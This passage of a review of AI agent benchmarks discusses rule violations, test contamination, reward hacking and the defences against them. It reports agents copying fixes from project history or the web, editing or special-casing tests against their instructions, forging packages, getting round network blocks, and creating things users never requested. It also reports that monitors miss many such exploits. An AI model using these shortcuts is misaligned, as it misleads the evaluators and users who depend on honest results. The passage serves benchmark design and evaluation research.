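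A failure to merge can be just as hard to interpret. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours reading 326 agent-written fixes that projects had closed without merging, and found 12 kinds of reasons why they weren't merged.

METR's question, whether the code would be merged, is still the more useful one for someone deciding whether to let an agent work on a project, because code that nobody will merge doesn't help the project's users. But whether the reported problem is gone is a different question, and a benchmark would do better to report a number for each than to replace one with the other.

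### Completing a web task within the rules

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the third case, in which the agent gets the right result but breaks a rule. It adds rules to tasks on WebArena's code-hosting and shop-management sites and on SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The benchmark has 375 tasks and 3,057 rules.

Some of the rules concern the result, such as never giving a new project the visibility setting "internal", which a grader can check at the end. Others concern the steps the agent takes. It may have to ask the user before it clicks the button that creates a group, or avoid all security pages. If rules conflict, the organisation's rules take priority over the user's preferences, which take priority over the task. The agent receives the rules and this order of priority in its prompt.

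The main measure is called Completion under Policy, or CuP. For each task t, let Cₜ be 1 if the agent passed all the success checks and 0 if it didn't, and let Vₜ be the number of rule violations. With T tasks in total,

CuP = (1/T) Σₜ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0],

where 1[Vₜ = 0] is 1 if the agent broke no rules and 0 otherwise. One violation therefore cancels all credit for the task, however minor it was.

To count violations, the grader examines the agent's actions, the pages it visited, the text it entered and the messages it sent. This brings back a limited form of path grading. Unlike Mind2Web, the benchmark lets the agent take any route that includes the required steps and avoids the forbidden ones.

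Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all built on GPT-4o, and counted a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeded:

| Agent | Completed | Completed within the rules | Share of completions that broke no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 59% |
| WorkArena's agent | 26.0% | 15.0% | 58% |
| WebVoyager's agent | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 62% |

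WebVoyager's agent has the best ratio, but Levy and colleagues say this is because it rarely gets far enough for the rules to apply. The most common violations were failing to ask for permission and doing or entering things the user hadn't requested. One agent couldn't find the page for reporting an issue in a project, so it started filling in the form for a new project and created one the user hadn't asked for.

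CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, although the raw completion rate hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack reliable ways to handle several constraints at once. The drop alone doesn't show this, because more rules also mean more chances to break one. If agents completed 24.3% of tasks in both groups, about 75% of their completions on one-rule tasks broke no rule. An agent that kept each of six rules with that probability, independently, would keep all six only 18% of the time, for a CuP of about 4%, which is lower than the observed 7.1%.

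The 2026 scores may also come from an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark. That version, which Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2025) presented at a workshop, had only 222 tasks and 646 rules, but its averages and scores by number of rules were exactly the same as those reported in 2026. And because GPT-4o is old by now, the scores are weak evidence of how well current agents follow rules.

A program checks whether the agent asked for permission by comparing its message with a required wording, so an agent that asks clearly in different words could fail. The simulated user always approves the request, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents accept a refusal.

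### What a program can check and what needs a person

A program can check many of the things that maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Besides running tests, it runs the project's own style checks and limits how many lines and which files the agent may change. It also runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. That check would have exposed the uninformative tests in the merged performance fixes.

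Other qualities need judgment to assess. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to create a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the screen's error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if the developers later change the function to write warnings to a file, most of that message will still go to the screen.

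FrontierCode has a language model judge such questions using criteria written by the project's maintainers. A patch that fails any criterion the maintainers marked as essential scores zero. The maintainers do their work before the agent starts, and each task took one of them more than 40 hours. This can reintroduce the problem of unstated requirements, since an agent may fail for breaking a convention that the task didn't mention. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, but it was assessing its own benchmark.

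Of the things both criteria leave out, unwanted changes to data are the easiest to check automatically, provided evaluators can read the data before and after the attempt and someone has specified which changes are harmless. When evaluators don't control the website, they have to look for unwanted changes in the record of the agent's actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing that record separately for side effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart, because criteria written in advance can't cover everything that might go wrong.

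Language models are not yet dependable at this kind of review. The AppWorld audit cites a test of model judges on 232 attempts with harmful side effects. GPT-5.5 did best, but it correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24% of them.

Programs can enforce a rule if it names a specific action, such as opening a certain page or asking before a deletion. A rule like "Don't bother customers unnecessarily" is harder to enforce this way because someone has to decide what counts as unnecessary. Even a small extra change can require such a judgment. In the AppWorld audit, one agent added the right songs to the queue and then started playing them. It passed both the original and the stricter tests, but whether it should have depends on whether the user wanted music at that moment.

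## How a score can be earned without doing the task

Most of the wrong verdicts described so far involved agents that tried to do the task. An agent can also raise its score without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. The score alone doesn't reveal this, so someone has to check whether the benchmark made reward hacking possible, and whether the agent did it or just made a mistake that the grader missed.

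A benchmark is exploitable if an agent could pass without doing the tasks, even if no agent ever has. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a Berkeley study, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) got near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. They also fully patched WebArena's flaws within three rounds of repairs.

A model exploits a benchmark only if it uses such a weakness in an ordinary run. When Datacurve examined SWE-bench Pro, the containers included each project's full version history, which contained the human-written fix. Most models didn't use it, but ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did in more than 12% of the runs reviewed.

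An honest error is a separate case. The agent that averaged a whole list instead of its two middle values passed a weak test with incorrect code, but the code was an attempt to calculate a median.

Each way of exploiting a benchmark depends on something that the grader wrongly takes for granted:

| What the agent does | What the grader wrongly trusts |
|---|---|
| Remembers the fix from its training | The model has never seen the solution |
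| Finds the fix during the run | The solution is out of reach |
| Writes code that gives the expected results only in the tests | Code that passes the tests also works elsewhere |
| Changes the tests or the software that runs them | The agent can't affect the grading |
| Gives a stock answer such as "N/A" | Only an agent that investigated would give that answer |

### Remembering the fix

Because AI developers train models on public code, a model may have seen SWE-bench's solutions before the evaluation starts, which researchers call contamination.

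In February 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what the tested model had memorized. GPT-5 was given the task, the gold patch and the tests, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. In the strongest cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

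All three models had memorized details of some tasks. Gemini received only the number of a Django task and returned details of the issue and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude reproduced four lines that a developer had removed from the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted the comment above them word for word. GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about a missing username and produced the exact condition that the developer had added, which also covered a missing password, although the prompt hadn't mentioned passwords.

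These examples are hard to explain without contamination, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks they came from. The test also shows what a model can recall under persistent questioning, which may be more than it uses when it works on the issue normally.

The Django task with the unstated parameter gives more direct evidence. In its reasoning during the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter, `edit_only`, in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behavior. This was not necessarily an attempt to cheat, since a programmer who knew the later version might choose the same name. But the model's success is weak evidence that it could have worked out the requirement from the issue.

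Remembering the developer's fix helps an agent most when the tests are overly strict, because such tests require a detail that even a skilled agent couldn't work out. On a fair task, an agent that can already write a correct fix gains nothing from remembering the developer's.

Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest how large this difference could be. Leading submissions already solved 88% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that the judges hadn't flagged as overspecified, so perfect memory could add at most about 46 tasks there. The same submissions solved only 31% of the flagged tasks, so perfect memory could add about 81 there, even though far fewer tasks were flagged.

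OpenAI ran the same contamination test on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. Endor Labs, a security company, found that the most common confirmed form of cheating on its own benchmark of security fixes was recalling solutions from training data.

Contamination probably affects WebArena's tasks unevenly. A model that has memorized the answer "Samantha Jones" can answer the question about cancelled orders without opening the shop's site, but one that has memorized what a forum post should contain still has to find the right community and submit the post. This is an inference from how the checks work, and the studies discussed here didn't measure it.

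### Looking up the fix

An agent that doesn't remember the solution may still be able to find it during the run. At the start of 2026, the developer IQuestLab reported that its model IQuest-Coder-V1 had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the evaluation used outdated containers that let the model see later changes to the code, including the fixes. IQuestLab repeated the evaluation in the official environment and got 76.2%, the score now on its *IQuest-Coder-V1* page. The page also includes the transcripts, so an oversight is more likely than an attempt to deceive.

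*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes the largest published audit of this behavior, by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An auditing model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. The auditor had the task and the whole transcript, but not the result of the attempt. It found that Claude had copied a fix from the public web in 57% of the attempts and from the project's history in 9%. Claude had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

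Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for downloads of software packages. Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, which suggests that the restrictions barely hindered ordinary work. The GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

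The restrictions also changed rankings. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth with open access to last under the restrictions.

An agent that looks up a fix might have solved the task without it, so not every such pass is undeserved. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 tasks and retrieved the fix for about 401 of them, but it passed only about 103 fewer when Cursor blocked access to the answers.

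Scale AI found something similar when it revised SWE-bench Pro. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that a leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, 237 of those successes held up. For IQuest-Coder, Wang and colleagues at Berkeley put the share of correct answers copied from the history at roughly a quarter. These figures allow a rough comparison:

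| Model and benchmark | Successes with a copied fix | Successes lost without access | Lost as a share of copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | About 102 | 26 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | About 401 | 103 | 26% |
| Model in Scale AI's test, SWE-bench Pro | 351 | 114 | 32% |

Only the last row compares the same tasks across runs. The other two compare total scores, so some of the change may have causes other than copying. Still, judging by all three rows, the models would have passed about seven in ten of these tasks without looking up the fix, though some of those passes may depend on memory. The share of the score that depended on copying is therefore smaller than the 63% in Cursor's audit, and Claude copied more often than the 14-point drop implies.

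Dan and colleagues cite a larger drop in an evaluation on SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, where blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures. Only 15 failures became passes, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the difference.

Training can reinforce copying, because a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend and reached about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way. The model had been finding solutions in the project's history. After they removed the history, they found that it had other shortcuts too.

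#### When looking something up is legitimate

Programmers read documentation, search for similar bugs and study old changes to a project. If a newer version of a library contains a fix for a bug, finding that fix may be the best way to help someone who uses the older version. An agent that does this hasn't necessarily broken any rule, unless its instructions forbid it.

In SWE-bench, the fix for each issue was written after the issue was reported, so an agent that looks it up is using information no developer had then. A reasonable standard is whether the information was available at that point. Old discussions and documentation would meet this standard, but the pull request that closed the issue would not.

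The environment can also prompt an agent to search for an existing solution. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The bug didn't appear because the container had a version of jq newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. Another agent found the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its code, which is much harder to defend as research than looking for an existing fix.

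Jain argues that evaluators should decide what they want to measure and set the agent's access accordingly. A benchmark of how well agents use a real codebase may need to give them the codebase's history and internet access. The resulting score can be useful, but it doesn't measure how well the agent would fix a bug that nobody has fixed before.

A reviewer can't always tell from the record of an agent's actions whether it was doing the task or gaming the score. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, lists behaviors that may indicate reward hacking, including searches through a project's history. Developers also search the history for ordinary reasons, so a reviewer has to check what the agent found and whether the agent copied it.

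### Passing tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured exploitation without having to guess what the agent intended. They changed tests to contradict the task and told agents to follow the task. An agent that follows the task will fail the tests, so a pass indicates that it put the tests ahead of the task.

ImpossibleBench makes two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, a test requires a wrong result, such as 5 from a function that should return 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that requires a different result for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both.

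Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers kept a change only if both the unchanged code and the original human fix failed the new tests, which left 349 tasks in each version. They also made 103 pairs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, but skipped this check because those problems had no standard solutions.

Agents could read and edit the tests, which they can't do in SWE-bench. They could also submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. An agent that always followed the task would have scored zero on the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but GPT-5 passed 76% of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%.

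The Claude models mostly edited the tests, even though they were told not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test or made a value count as equal to anything. These methods left the tests intact, but the code no longer did what the user had asked.

How often GPT-5 passed the conflicting tasks depended heavily on the set-up:

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
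|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of the loosest | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Hidden tests | SWE-bench | 54% | Near zero |

The loosest prompt told the agent both to follow the task and to pass every test, which is impossible here. The strictest prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. This instruction almost eliminated exploitation by GPT-5 on the short problems, but o3 still passed 33% of them. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt had much less effect on GPT-5 and lowered Opus 4.1's pass rate only from 55% to 50%.

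A formal way to stop also worked better for o3, cutting its rate from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Opus 4.1. Repeated attempts with feedback raised the average rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% across all the models tested, and raised legitimate success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Opus 4.1. Agents could still write code aimed at particular tests, though. Hiding the tests worked better but lowered scores on the original tasks, since agents could no longer use them to check their work. SWE-bench already hides the tests that decide whether the issue is fixed, so GPT-5's 76% doesn't mean that three quarters of its ordinary SWE-bench successes are false.

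A few passes may also have innocent explanations. Most agents that passed with the tests hidden seemed to have written unusually general code that happened to accept the unexpected case. In another example, Opus 4.1 made Django prefer an old setting over its replacement, as the altered test required, and said this was for backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

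### Whether models know they are cheating

In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR describes monitoring models' written reasoning to find reward hacking in its own evaluations. It concluded that the models knew their behavior went against what users wanted and did it anyway. It also detected many cases of cheating when it evaluated GPT-5 before release.

In a METR experiment reported in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." It cheated in 95% of runs when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and in 70% with each of two other prompts, one of which said that the work would help Alzheimer's research. Without knowing the number of runs, it is hard to say whether any of these differences is real, but none of the prompts came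 close to stopping the cheating.

A small follow-up project published by BlueDot Impact had more success reducing cheating with a threat. OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task from METR's benchmark RE-Bench, and clearer instructions didn't help. After the researcher added that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three of ten runs. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one model on one task.

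Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's results suggest that they do, except for the GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general pattern, but newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less reward hacking among more capable models. The tests gave models different opportunities to cheat, so these results may not conflict.

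### Defences

#### Grading in a clean environment

SWE-bench Pro originally ran its tests in the container the agent had just used. The grader restored the test files but relied on other software in the container, which the agent could have changed. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any of the project's source code.

The new grader saves the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. Closing the network had not been enough, because some agents that couldn't download a fix altered or forged the packages that the project depended on. Those changes don't appear in the patch, so they don't carry over to the fresh copy. The grader also undoes any changes to the test files before it runs the tests. This replaces an instruction telling agents not to edit those files.

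A fresh copy removes everything outside the patch, but the tests still have to run the patch's code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that treats this code as potentially hostile. It runs the code under an account that can't write the grade, and gives no credit for a step if fewer tests run than expected. For some tasks based on public tests, the grader also uses altered versions of those tests whose expected results the agent has never seen, so code that only stores the published answers would fail.

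#### Keeping answers out of reach

Deleting a project's later history removes the most obvious source of answers. SWE-bench's developers have done this in their containers, which they cleaned further in early 2026. But models can find other copies. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models recovered missing code from build files and duplicate source folders left in the environment. The researchers removed these as well as the history.

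The benchmark's own messages can also reveal answers. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found that 60 of its training environments had given the model some form of the reference solution, most often through feedback, error messages or extra data attached to tool results. The environments now return only correctness, scores and counts.

Blocking the internet is harder when a task requires downloading software. In one of *Avalon-M1*'s environments, 11 of the 19 attempts that earned full marks had fetched material from the network. The researchers allowed the downloads needed for setup, then restricted network access before the agent's first command.

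Evaluators can block known sites or permit only approved ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a set-up that hides the history and blocks GitHub's addresses, but warns that the fixes may not be comprehensive. A blocklist can miss copies on other sites. Dan and colleagues allow the agent's container to contact only the service that runs the model. With the network open, the agent contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 transcripts, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was working on.

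Claude Opus 5 still scored 99.4% on the repaired benchmark with these restrictions. It couldn't have copied fixes from the web or the project's history, although it may have remembered some from training.

The restrictions also have to withstand an agent that tries to get around them. Rogero reports that when the Qwen team blocked some ways of reaching GitHub, the agents it trained looked for workarounds. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

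#### Private tasks

A clean container or a closed network can't remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI therefore recommends privately written tasks, and Jain gives similar reasons for Cursor's own benchmark, which uses private code. If the solutions have never been public, agents can also keep their normal internet access.

Keeping a benchmark's code private protects the answer only if the agent can't reach it. The software company Superconductor built a benchmark from its own codebase and noticed that one solution by Composer 2.5 was suspiciously close to the original change. The agent had found the original and copied it. Other agents had also found solutions in the project's history or its other branches.

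Keeping tasks private makes it harder for outsiders to find unfair tests or check a published score, but future models may train on tasks that are public.

#### Reading the transcripts

Reviewing transcripts can catch shortcuts that nobody thought to block. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Poolside found leaks in all four agent benchmarks it used. Poolside removed the leaked history, then had a model and people check the final runs for cheating, and they found no significant cases.

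A review that finds no cheating is good evidence only if the reviewer would have noticed it. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude models as monitors on transcripts that had passed impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the passes on short problems, but on SWE-bench tasks Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Opus 4 accepted the backward-compatibility explanation, for example. If a model cheats in 20% of its runs and the monitor catches 60% of exploits, the review will find cheating in only 12% of runs.

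METR's results suggest that monitors do better when the agent has to reason in writing. In a separate experiment, models had access to clues for questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always revealed what it was doing. A simple shortcut may leave less evidence, since the model can take it without writing much reasoning.

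Benchmark designers can make some shortcuts easier to detect by adding markers to the benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses markers that show when an agent has opened a hidden solution or test file. A marker appears only when the agent has actually opened one of these files, so detection doesn't depend on a monitor's interpretation. The markers detect only these two shortcuts, so the reported rates are a lower bound on how often agents take shortcuts.
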